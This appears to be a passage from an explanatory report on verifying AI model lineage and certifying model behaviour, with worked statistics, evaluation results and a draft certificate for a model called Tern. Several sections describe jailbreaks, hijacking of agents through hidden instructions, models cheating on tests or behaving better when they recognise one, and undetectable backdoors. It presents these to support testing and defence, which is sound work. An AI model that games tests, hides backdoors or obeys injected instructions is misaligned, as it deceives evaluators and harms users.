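Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a descendant's weights stay close to its parent's. The corresponding weights of two separately trained models barely match, even if the models share a design and training text. Each model starts from different random numbers, and nothing in training determines which internal unit ends up with which function. The unit that responds to dates might be number 17 in one model and number 4,802 in the other.

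Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two lists of weights. It is 1 when one list is a scaled-up copy of the other and near 0 when they are unrelated. For unrelated lists of n numbers that average zero, chance alone gives a value of around 1/√n. With 16 million weights, that is 1/4,000, or 0.00025, so even a similarity of 0.1 would need an explanation other than chance.

Cisco's kit combines five measurements. One compares corresponding weights directly. Two use the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or part of a word. A fourth tracks the overall size of the weights from the first layer to the last. The fifth uses the small normalisation layers, because fine-tuning barely changes them. The mistaken accusation against Upstage relied on these weights. The kit averages the five results, so one misleading measurement does less harm.

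Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues offer a more rigorous method in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). It relies on the fact that a model's internal units have no natural order. Anyone can shuffle them, along with their connections, and the model will still give the same answers. If model A has nothing to do with model B, shuffled copies of A should resemble B about as much as A itself does. The tester therefore does the following:

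1. Measure the similarity between A and B.
2. Shuffle A's units at random, measure again, and repeat this 9,999 times.
3. Count the shuffled copies that resemble B at least as closely as the original A does.

If there are none, the p-value, which is the probability of such a result with unrelated models, is 1 in 10,000. Zhu and colleagues also found a shortcut that gives much smaller p-values with fewer repetitions. They compared all 210 pairs among 21 models of one design and found all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, was built from Meta's Llama 2 by further training on 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 37.5 per cent as many as Llama 2 had originally learned from.

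The calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with the order of the units. A developer could fine-tune a Chinese model and then shuffle its units without customers noticing, and the test would probably miss the descent. Zhu and colleagues built another test that first matches the corresponding units in the two models. It works despite shuffling, changes of design and even layers retrained from scratch. It doesn't give exact probabilities, although its scores for 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as true p-values would be. It can also test parts of a model separately, which helps when a developer has borrowed only one part, as Naver did.

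Resemblance is harder to interpret when two models come from the same developer. The versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion weights share a training recipe, but Cisco's definition treats such siblings as independent because neither inherited the other's weights. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) studied more than 110 pairs of models. Earlier measures could identify models with a shared base, but could not reliably distinguish siblings from unrelated models. The paper's own measure, which compares the size of the weights layer by layer, distinguished them better.

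One of those earlier measures had already supported a public accusation. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, and called this "compelling evidence" that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's. Huawei denied the accusation. The measure reduces each layer to a single statistic, and separately trained models can show similar patterns from layer to layer. Chen and colleagues found that its scores for unrelated models overlapped considerably with its scores for siblings. The accusation may still be right, but a high correlation on this measure isn't enough to establish it.

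A tester who has the model's file can also examine how the model processes prompts. In *AttnDiff*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models 60 pairs of slightly different prompts and compared how each model's attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another, shifted from one prompt to the other. Similarity was above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated families.

### Questioning a model from outside

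A buyer who rents access to a model can't compare its weights and can only ask it questions. When a teacher suspects two pupils of copying, the same odd mistakes are much stronger evidence than the same right answers. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) apply this to multiple-choice questions. From 3,000 questions in a public test, they pick 40 on which the source model firmly chooses a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom chooses. They then put these 40 to the suspect model and count how often it chooses the same wrong answer as the source.

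In one example, the source was Qwen-2.5-7B. A version fine-tuned to follow instructions repeated 39 of the source's 40 choices, and a model classed as unrelated repeated 10. With 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21, so most of the test's ability to tell the two models apart comes from choosing the questions well.

Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma found 87.8 per cent of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly matched 1 per cent of the unrelated ones. Four rival methods found between 7 and 19 per cent, with LLMPrint last. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, had reported much better results from a test on about 700 variants of five base models, where LLMPrint found most descendants with almost no false matches.

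The format of the questions seems to explain part of this gap. In the main comparison, the testers often gave the source model plain text to complete but questioned the suspect model through a chat format. When they used plain text for both, the best rival's detection rate rose to 81.6 per cent, against 89.8 for Stemma. A certifier should therefore measure a test's error rates under the conditions in which it will use the test.

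Two models can also behave alike when neither descends from the other. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its real descendant. Stemma also assumes that nobody is trying to evade it. Its questions come from a public collection, so a developer could train a model to answer them differently. Private questions would make this harder.

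### A faint memory of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test checks for a pattern that an unrelated model could show only by chance. Developers normally shuffle their training text, and a model retains text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. The base model's developer takes passages from that text and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. If the probabilities tend to rise with the passages' position in the shuffled order, the suspect model probably descends from the base model. A model trained separately on the same text would have received it in a different order.

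The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample can make it unmistakable. The strength of the evidence, in standard errors, is roughly the correlation times the square root of the number of passages. With a correlation of 0.01 and a million passages, that is:

0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10

Chance almost never produces a result 10 standard errors from zero.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models whose developers published the training data. In all but six cases the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. The three models with the weakest results went undetected, but they were small and further training had badly damaged them. The test also showed that a Pythia model many researchers use was almost certainly trained on a different version of the dataset than its documentation states.

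Whoever runs the test needs the training text in its original order, which few commercial developers would hand over. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only one part, such as the Wikipedia articles. A developer could also run the test privately, but then everyone else would have to trust the result. This gives certifiers another reason to ask developers to commit to the order of their data before training starts.

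### Nvidia's models and their Qwen relatives

Chang and colleagues (August 2026) compared two methods on Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose base models Nvidia has documented. Cisco compared weights across a catalogue of 184 models, while VAIL compared the behaviour of 1,159 models, using the scores each model gives to possible next words after fixed inputs.

For each Nemotron model, they listed its nearest neighbours, 15 in Cisco's catalogue and 100 in VAIL's, and counted the Qwen models among them.

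| | Cisco, by weights | VAIL, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron models built on Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron models built on Nvidia's own bases | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Nemotron models built on Meta's Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Dividing the first row by the last gives the enrichment, which is 1.74 for Cisco and 1.89 for VAIL. Nemotron models built on Qwen had nearly twice as many Qwen neighbours as expected from the make-up of the catalogues. The comparison families, from Google and Meta, had no such excess. Qwen models appeared among the neighbours of Google's models at 0.81 times the expected rate by weights and 1.00 times by behaviour. For Meta's models, the figures were 0.30 and 0.15. Chang and colleagues do not treat these families as proven independent of Qwen, because a developer may not disclose everything it used.

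Individual models vary widely around these averages. By Cisco's method, the Qwen share ranged from 7 to 33 per cent both among models built on Qwen and among models built on Nvidia's own bases. In VAIL's catalogue, at least one model built on Qwen had no Qwen neighbours. An official who knew only one model's percentage often could not tell which group it belonged to. A direct comparison with the suspected parent would be much more informative.

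Chang and colleagues say that their results agree with the documented lineage but do not prove how any particular model was made. The results also do not show where training data came from, whether Alibaba still has any control over a model, or whether the model is secure.

### How many matches would be false

Cisco tested its toolkit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and the toolkit got four wrong. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that 98.1 per cent of the toolkit's matches were correct and that it found 94.6 per cent of the related pairs. Together, these figures imply three missed related pairs and one false match. Cisco attributes all four errors to drastic changes to a model, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers.

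Suppose a government uses the kit to scan 1,000 models, 50 of which secretly descend from a base model it restricts. The kit would find about 47 of them. If it also wrongly matched 1 in 56 of the other 950, it would flag about 17 more. Just over a quarter of the 64 matches would then be false, even though the kit is right about 96 per cent of the time on Cisco's benchmark.

A single error in 56 is also too little evidence to estimate the rate of false matches precisely. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 8 per cent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the scan would flag about 78 unrelated models, and most of its matches would be false.

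The kit could perform even worse on new models. Cisco's documentation says that the company set the importance of each measurement using a 111-pair benchmark, apparently the same one on which it then scored the kit. The kit can also return a "Confirmed Match" because two models share a design, without comparing their weights. An honest team that borrowed a design, as South Korea's programme allowed, could therefore get this result. Cisco says, however, that the kit correctly separated independent reproductions of popular designs in its benchmark. Chang and colleagues avoided the problem in the Nemotron study by using only the weight measurements.

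A false match becomes more likely when a model is checked against a whole library. If each comparison has a 1 per cent chance of a false match, a model checked against 150 unrelated base models will match 1.5 of them on average. A match with a p-value of 10⁻⁸ is still strong evidence after many comparisons, unlike a high similarity score from a method whose error rate is untested.

Officials could retest the 64 flagged models with Stemma, again at the 1 per cent threshold. About 41 of the 47 true matches would remain, and probably none of the 17 false ones. This assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated, but models that share training data and methods may resemble each other in both weights and behaviour.

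### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation is harder to detect because it need not copy any weights. A student model can start from its own random weights, so its final weights may match the teacher's no better than an unrelated model's would. Zhu and colleagues define such a pair as independent, and their test is not meant to detect the relationship. Cisco's *Model Provenance Constitution*, which Chang and colleagues use as their definition of descent, counts the student as a descendant of the teacher. But the kit's known failures include distilled models, so a government that adopted Cisco's definition could not rely on the kit to enforce it.

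*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its measurements remain stable under "distillation-related modifications". This may be because many distilled models also start from an existing model's weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B began with Qwen weights and learned from answers written by DeepSeek's R1. A weight test could link it to Qwen but would show no connection with R1. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models on this distilled model, and Chang and colleagues grouped the Nemotron model with the Qwen descendants. An agency enforcing the American order against DeepSeek would also need to know about the link to R1.

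A model's behaviour may carry traces of another model whose output it was trained on, but these traces are hard to interpret. Nemotron models built on Nvidia's own bases had no more Qwen neighbours than expected when compared by weights, but 1.37 times the expected number when compared by behaviour. Nvidia has documented using Qwen models to produce training text, which could explain the difference, but Chang and colleagues could not rule out chance or differences between the catalogues and methods. Two models can also behave alike because both learned from the same websites.

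If the tester can obtain the training text, testing it may be easier than testing the student. Kuditipudi and colleagues devised a test for whether text came from a particular model, which counts the phrases the text shares with each stage of that model's training data. The test needs at least several hundred thousand tokens, which is a lot for a social media account but very little for a training set. The test's power fell when the model that wrote the text had gone through much further training. A more sensitive version can work with a few hundred tokens, but the tester has to retrain part of the model several times.

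### What should come before a penalty

Cisco's *Constitution* accepts three kinds of evidence that one model descends from another: official documentation that names the parent and the method, direct verification of the files or a repeatable derivation, and authoritative outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. When the evidence is ambiguous, Cisco classes the models as independent, arguing that a false accusation does immediate harm, whereas later reviews and audits can catch a missed relationship.

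That rule is sensible for accusations, although wide citation is weak evidence because people often cite disputed claims. The rule suits a buyer less well. An agency that misses a hidden ancestor may install an inherited backdoor, and the mistake will go unnoticed unless someone reviews the model later. The agency can reasonably ask more questions or choose another supplier on evidence too weak to justify a fine.

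The developers of these tests mostly present them as aids to an investigation. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, describe such tools as a first screening before more expensive checks by experts. Their method gives investigators a short list of possible ancestors and limits the chance of leaving out a true one. When they hid two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both 96 per cent of the time and averaged 2.1 models. None of the models they tested had more than 3 billion weights. Zhang, Safronov and Martin say that Stemma should not be the sole basis for enforcement. Cisco, describing its fingerprint library on Hugging Face, also warns against treating similarity scores as legal proof.

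A single match should therefore lead to a request for training records. Upstage answered its accuser within a day because it had kept its records. Before a government excludes a developer, it should get a match from a second type of test and give the developer a chance to explain. A fine should require evidence that an independent laboratory can reproduce, such as an exact p-value computed from the two models' files or a rerun of the training. If the offence is making a false statement, officials also need to show that the developer knew or should have known the truth, because the developer's supplier may have deceived it.

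### Testing Tern

The Canadian firm admits that Tern descends from a Chinese base model, so an auditor only needs to confirm it. An auditor who has both models' files can use Zhu and colleagues' method. The Norwegian training used a tenth as much compute as the base model's training, and the method still worked on Llemma, which had much more further training relative to its own base. Unless somebody has shuffled Tern's units, the evidence of a match should be overwhelming.

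Weight similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model is the parent, although here the base's earlier publication date does. Weight similarity may also fail to distinguish the base from a close relative, such as a version that the Chinese publisher lightly fine-tuned. Repeating the first segment of the Norwegian training would show which one the training started from.

If the American agency only rents access to Tern, it can use Stemma instead. The base model is public, so the agency can find 40 suitable questions itself, preferably from a private collection.

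If the weights of the American model that wrote Tern's training text are secret, the auditor can't examine them, and comparing them with Tern's would probably show nothing anyway. The American model's developer could run Kuditipudi and colleagues' test on that text if it had kept a record of the order in which the model saw its own training data. But their experiments used small or fully open models, so the result would be less certain for a leading commercial one.

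The auditor should also compare the Chinese base with older models in the library. A strong match would cast doubt on any claim that the publisher trained it from scratch. If nothing matched, the base could still descend from an unpublished model, or have been trained on an American model's answers.

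## Certifying what a model does and how it was made

The American agency could have complete proof of Tern's ancestry and still not know whether Tern writes secure code or refuses to plan a break-in. Claims that it does are property claims, and the evidence needed for a property claim depends on whether the property can be observed in the finished model. A tester can measure accuracy, refusals and political slant by asking Tern questions. But questioning Tern cannot establish whether the Canadian firm had a licence for its training text, how much compute it used, or whether it carried out the safety checks it advertises, so a certifier has to examine how the firm made the model.

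Food labels have the same division. A laboratory can measure the fat in milk, but organic milk may be chemically identical to ordinary milk, so an organic certifier inspects the farm and compares its feed purchases and milk sales with the size of the herd. A laboratory test can expose a false organic label by finding pesticide residue, but finding none doesn't prove that the milk is organic. Similarly, if a model recites a patient's file, the claim that its training text contained no medical records is false, but if it recites nothing, that is only weak evidence for the claim.

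### How an emissions verifier works

The EU has recently built a large system for certifying production. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism charges importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the greenhouse gases released in making them. According to the National Law Review, the charge follows the price of the emission allowances that European producers buy. Nobody can tell from a steel bar at the port how much gas was released in making it, so the evidence has to come from the plant.

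Plants can calculate their emissions from metered quantities combined with laboratory results or standard values, as VATupdate explains. Suppose a steelworks burns 50,000 tonnes of coal in a year, and a laboratory finds that the coal is 80 per cent carbon. Each tonne of carbon produces about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide when it burns, so the total is:

50,000 × 0.8 × 3.67 ≈ 147,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide

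If the works made 75,000 tonnes of steel that year, each tonne of steel accounts for about 1.96 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

A verifier then checks the inputs to this sum. It reads the plant's monitoring plan, which lists the sources of emissions and how staff measure them, and decides where errors are most likely. It compares a sample of the figures with meter readings, coal invoices and laboratory reports. It normally must visit the plant, although the European Commission lets verifiers make some visits virtually. The European Commission (2025) sets a threshold for each kind of good, below which errors do not count as material. A national accreditation body approves verifiers and can suspend those that do poor work.

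Finnish Customs' *Implementing Regulation on determining default values for the CBAM* (2026) confirms that an importer without verified figures can declare a default value instead. EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic* reports that the Commission adds a mark-up of 10 per cent in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027 and 30 per cent in 2028. If the default for the steelworks' country were 2.5 tonnes, the importer would have to declare 2.75 in 2026 and 3.25 in 2028, compared with a verified figure of 1.96. If nobody can identify the origin of an input, the importer must use the highest default for any country, plus the mark-up, according to EUROMETAL.

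Default values reward clean plants for opening their records, but they also let dirty plants avoid reporting their high emissions. A steelworks that emitted 4 tonnes per tonne of steel would do better to withhold its data and let its customers declare the default of 2.75. The Commission phased in the mark-ups partly because it expected too few verifiers at first. It has also had to correct the tables of defaults, adding missing values for countries such as Zambia and Zimbabwe.

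Certifiers of AI models could treat gaps in a firm's records the same way. They would count training text with no recorded source as unlicensed, and assume that undocumented compute was the most the firm's chips could have performed. The American conflict-minerals rule, by contrast, accepts "unable to determine" as an answer.

Compute suits this method well, because a verifier can calculate it from two separate sets of records. Suppose the data centre's bills show that the Canadian firm rented 500 chips for 20 days, or 1.73 million seconds. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second and training used 40 per cent of that capacity, the total is:

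500 × 1.73 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ calculations

The training log gives the second estimate. Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each weight in use. If Tern uses 30 billion weights at a time and the log shows 1.9 trillion tokens, the total is:

6 × 30 billion × 1.9 trillion ≈ 3.4 × 10²³ calculations

Real figures would rarely match so closely, because the share of capacity that training uses varies a lot. But if the bills implied three times as much compute as the log, the verifier should ask what else the chips were doing. If the firm had lost its log, the default estimate would be the chips' full capacity, about 8.6 × 10²³ operations.

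### A mark for licensed training data

Developers can already get a production certificate for their training data. Under Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, all data used to train a model must be supplied for training under a contract with the rights holder, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. The developer must also check its suppliers' rights and keep records of the data used for each model.

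The same conditions apply to any outside model that the developer builds on and to any model that generated synthetic data for it. This is the best part of the standard, because otherwise a developer could train one model on pirated books, have it generate new text, and declare that text its own property. Tern would probably fail on two counts, because the Canadian firm can't show what its Chinese base model was trained on, and the American model that generated the further training text would also have to meet the conditions.

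An applicant to Fairly Trained fills in a short form and then sends a full written submission. Fairly Trained reviews the submission, may ask for more information, and re-evaluates the certificate every year. A company with revenue below $100,000 pays $150 to apply and $500 a year, and one with more than $10 million pays $500 to apply and $6,000 a year. Small developers can afford these fees, but the fees could not cover a serious inspection of a large training set. The published procedure does not mention a site visit or a sample of the data. The certificate therefore shows that an outsider has read the developer's account and found it satisfactory, whereas an emissions verifier would also check records such as invoices.

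### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has published the most detailed official tests of foreign models. NIST has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the American telecoms agency NTIA, quotes a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met criteria set in advance. CAISI's reports are not certificates, because CAISI sets no pass mark, but they show how much detail a certificate would need.

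For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the open-weight model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, and ran it on their own servers. They first reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that their set-up worked. They then sent the model 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, with and without a jailbreak (wording meant to get a model past its safeguards), and it refused most of them. But it never refused when they had it work as an agent, using software tools over many steps, on ten tasks that involved turning a known flaw into a working attack. A certificate that GLM-5.2 "refuses to help with cyberattacks" would therefore be roughly true of the first test but false of the second.

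CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an agent reads. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. DeepSeek's models had done much worse a year earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, that model also answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models both come from Chinese developers, so a country-of-origin label would not have shown this difference.

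In its safeguard comparisons, CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters and GLM-5.2 without any, because a company that downloads the weights gets no filters. This is reasonable for a buyer choosing between the products as supplied, but it is less informative about the weights themselves, and a German host could add its own filters.

Political slant depends heavily on the language of the question. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points about 26 per cent of the time in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. Tern's German buyers should therefore ask for a test in German. The choice of questions matters too. CAISI warned that these scores cannot be compared with its earlier ones because it had expanded the question set. Questions about Taiwan or Tiananmen also would not measure a model's preference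 for escalation. Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan measured this for *Hawkish AI?* with more than 400 international crisis scenarios, and found that a DeepSeek model's preferences resembled those of models known to favour escalation.

CAISI's most disputed figure concerns ability. CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's own results implied about two. CAISI combined nine benchmarks using a method from school examinations, which gives every model an ability score and every task a difficulty score:

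probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A program finds the scores that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, where every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 per cent of tasks at a difficulty where V4 Pro solves half.

CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included non-public ones, which DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on. Both are good answers to a suspicion of bias. But Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argue that three of the nine benchmarks produced most of the gap. CAISI had run only part of one of these on V4 Pro and estimated the rest. An index from the research group Epoch AI, which applies a similar method to other benchmarks, shows a gap of three to seven months. Brand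 and Lambert also object that CAISI gave every model the same simple tools, although developers train models to work with particular software. Lambert thinks the true gap is larger than Brand does. A certificate should list each benchmark's score, because a number of months alone would hide all these choices.

The political presentation of CAISI's results is another problem. The American commerce secretary said the 2025 report showed that "American AI dominates". In disclaimers quoted by MeriTalk, CAISI called the results preliminary and said that including a model did not imply endorsement. The centre's official tasks now include ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards, which will not reassure a German office that has to rely on its scores.

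Joint testing could help. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The joint report also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent on a benchmark called ExploitBench. CAISI's own report, dated two weeks earlier, gives it 21.4 per cent. Neither report explains the difference, which may come from the test settings. Two laboratories that certify the same model need to agree in advance on how large a difference in scores they will accept.

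### What a passed test leaves open

A model that gets a perfect score on a small test may still fail often. If Tern refused all 30 requests in a test like CAISI's, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be nearly 10 per cent, because a model that fails a tenth of the time would refuse 30 requests in a row with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a laboratory would need about 3,000 refusals in a row. The result would also apply only to requests like those in the test, and an attacker will try others.

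Models can also pass a test without having the property it is meant to measure. An agent might cheat by finding the answers online, for example, or by exploiting an error in the scoring program. CAISI has described how models cheat on tests of agents and how its staff use AI tools to look for cheating in the transcripts. Some models can also recognise a test and may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Testers can disguise their questions as everyday work, but they can't be sure that models won't recognise the test.

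A backdoor is the worst case, because a tester is unlikely to find its trigger by chance. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can plant triggers that no efficient test will find. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on every sample the bank tries, but the company can tell any customer how to change a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model always approves it.

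The paper's first construction works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The developer adds a component that checks for a digital signature hidden in the fine details of the input and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester who can only query the model has almost no chance of finding even one input on which it differs from the original. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, and online banking relies on the same assumption. A tester who can inspect the model's weights might still notice the extra component.

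The second construction hides a backdoor even from testers who have the weights and the training data. The developer runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple types of classifier, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that no program can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time, such as finding a faint planted pattern in random data. This second theorem does not cover Tern, which is a much more complicated kind of model. Tern could still have a backdoor that testers would miss, since nobody has proved that they can always find backdoors in large language models.

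Retraining does not reliably remove backdoors, because the signature-based ones can survive it. Adding random noise to the inputs can disrupt a trigger, but only if the user knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. A verifier could also supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the developer used them. This works when a customer specifies the whole training procedure, but not when the customer is paying for the developer's expertise or downloading a finished model.

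Later work has narrowed the threat from one common attack, poisoning, in which the developer or an outsider plants the backdoor by adding training examples that show when it should fire. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a trigger rule installed only through the labels on such examples cannot stay secret in the way a cryptographic key does. If the attacker's training procedure can teach a model the rule from 10,000 labelled examples, a defender with 10,000 such examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot hide the rule by making it more complex. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

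However, the defender needs the weights and a good supply of known triggers, and Kaneko does not show how to discover that a backdoor exists. The result is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators have examples to work from. It also doesn't cover attackers who can write to the weights directly or choose the random numbers. Kaneko points to a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that hides a secret in the weights this way. The publisher of Tern's base model controlled the weights, the program and the random numbers, so the American agency can't rely on Kaneko's theorem. The House Homeland Security Committee also reports that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

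A certifier can state which backdoor searches a laboratory ran and that they found nothing, but it should not certify that a model has no backdoor. If the agency can't accept the remaining risk, it should limit what Tern can reach, for instance by blocking its access to passwords and outside networks.

### When a certificate stops being true

Test results for a model do not automatically apply to a fine-tuned or rounded copy, which has its own hash. CAISI tested a rounded version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai itself seemed to serve that version. A certificate based on those tests would have to include the rounded file's hash.

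New instructions can change a model's behaviour while its weights stay the same. A company that deploys a model usually gives it standing instructions, which the model reads before each conversation. Z.ai recommends a few lines of instructions on formatting answers to mathematics questions, and CAISI found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without them. Instructions to be as helpful as possible could affect refusals much more. The certificate should therefore include a hash of the standing instructions and the filter settings, or list the changes a customer may make without a new test.

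An online service is harder to check, because its operator can replace the model overnight and customers receive only the answers. The agency can make spot checks. Suppose Tern's certificate says that it refuses 95 per cent of a certain class of requests, and the agency sends 100 new ones each month from an ordinary account. If the rate were still 95 per cent, fewer than 89 refusals would occur in less than one month in 100, so the agency could treat a count that low as a sign that the rate had fallen. Each monthly check would catch a fall to 80 per cent about 98 per cent of the time, but a fall to 92 per cent would usually go unnoticed for months.

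Certificates for behaviour also need an expiry date, even if nobody changes the model, because attackers invent new jailbreaks and laboratories develop better tests. Testing only at the time of purchase would miss both. NIST says that CAISI has agreed to support the General Services Administration's evaluations at the procurement stage, which would give the American agency a baseline for later checks.

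### Tests and audits that keep secrets

Attested hardware can make test results harder to fake. The machine runs the test in a sealed area and signs the score along with hashes of the weights, the test and the scoring program. Allen and colleagues note that organisations have repeatedly been suspected of running a different program from the one they claimed. For an online service, the hardware could attach a similar signature to each answer, which would expose any silent replacement of the model.

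A developer could still run the test 20 times and submit only the best result. The certifier can prevent this by registering the test in advance and having the hardware number every run.

The sealed area also helps with a common dispute between developers and testers. The Canadian firm may not want to hand over Tern's weights, and the laboratory may not want to reveal its questions, because the firm could train Tern on them. Both can encrypt their files for the sealed area, which decrypts them internally and releases only the score. Each side has to inspect the program before the run, since a malicious test could leak weights disguised as results. They should also limit the number of runs, because every score reveals a little about the questions. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for analysing data without copying them.

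With a zero-knowledge proof, the firm could show that a committed model achieved a stated score on a committed test, without anyone having to trust the hardware. Checking the proof usually takes far less computation than repeating the test, but producing one for a large model is as impractical as producing a proof of training.

Auditors can check training data without copying the whole collection. The firm hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which it gives to the auditor. The auditor picks documents at random, and the firm shows each one with its licence. The firm can prove that a document belongs to a collection of a billion by supplying about 30 other hashes. If 1 per cent of the documents had no licence, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The auditor learns almost nothing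 about the documents outside the sample. The method does not detect training documents that the firm left out of the hashed collection, so the auditor also needs evidence that the firm trained Tern on this collection and no other.

### Tern's property lines

The following table drafts the property section of Tern's certificate. The numbers of tests and the expiry periods are suggestions.

| Claim | Evidence | When it lapses |
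|---|---|---|
| Tern repairs a stated share of software faults | laboratory's score on a private test, with tools and settings listed | after 12 months, or when the weights or instructions change |
| Its code is no less secure when a prompt touches on Chinese politics | 2,000 coding tasks, each with and without a political reference | after 12 months, or when the weights or instructions change |
| It refuses requests to help with break-ins at a stated rate | 3,000 requests, plus separate tasks in which Tern works as an agent | after 6 months, when weights, instructions or filters change, or after a failed spot check |
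| Its political slant is within stated limits in English and German | a question set agreed by both countries' laboratories | after 12 months, or when the weights or instructions change |
| A laboratory searched for backdoors and found none | a list of the methods used | after 6 months, or when a better method appears |
| The Norwegian training used 100 units of compute | data-centre bills and training logs | never, unless new evidence contradicts it |
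| The firm had permission to train on the American model's text | the contract, and a random sample of the text | never, but the issuer reviews it if the American developer objects |
| The base model's training data had licences | none, so the default applies | not certified |
| The firm ran its stated safety checks before release | dated reports and test logs | never, but it covers this version only |

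For the second claim, suppose that about 10 per cent of Tern's code has a security flaw in ordinary use. With 2,000 tasks in each condition, the laboratory could estimate the effect of political prompts on that rate to within about two percentage points. It could rule out a large effect, but not a very small one.

If a German customer fine-tunes Tern on its own documents, the claims about the Norwegian training remain true of that part of the new model's history. The customer would need to record its own training and run new tests for the claims about behaviour. To save money, it could repeat only the tests that matter for its use. A company that uses Tern to summarise invoices may not need the political test, but if it lets Tern read incoming email, it should add a hijacking test, which the table does not include.

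## Choosing, paying and checking the auditors

Few buyers of Tern could repeat its training or examine its training text, so they would rely on an auditor to do it. If the Canadian firm chooses and pays that auditor, buyers can't be sure the auditor would report any problems it found.

Auditor capture means that an auditor comes to serve the company it audits instead of the people who rely on its report. This can happen without bribery. Companies usually choose their own auditors, so a reputation for leniency attracts clients, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to overlook faults. Auditors also need access to the company's records, and the company may be slow to help an auditor who has embarrassed it. Finally, people move between auditing firms and the companies they audit, and few auditors want to offend a company that might later hire them.

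Human Rights Watch interviewed factory auditors whose clients had asked them to delete findings, or to pass on the serious ones orally or in a separate email. Several experts said the pressure was greater when the auditor was hired by the factory than by the brand buying its goods.

### The experiment in Gujarat

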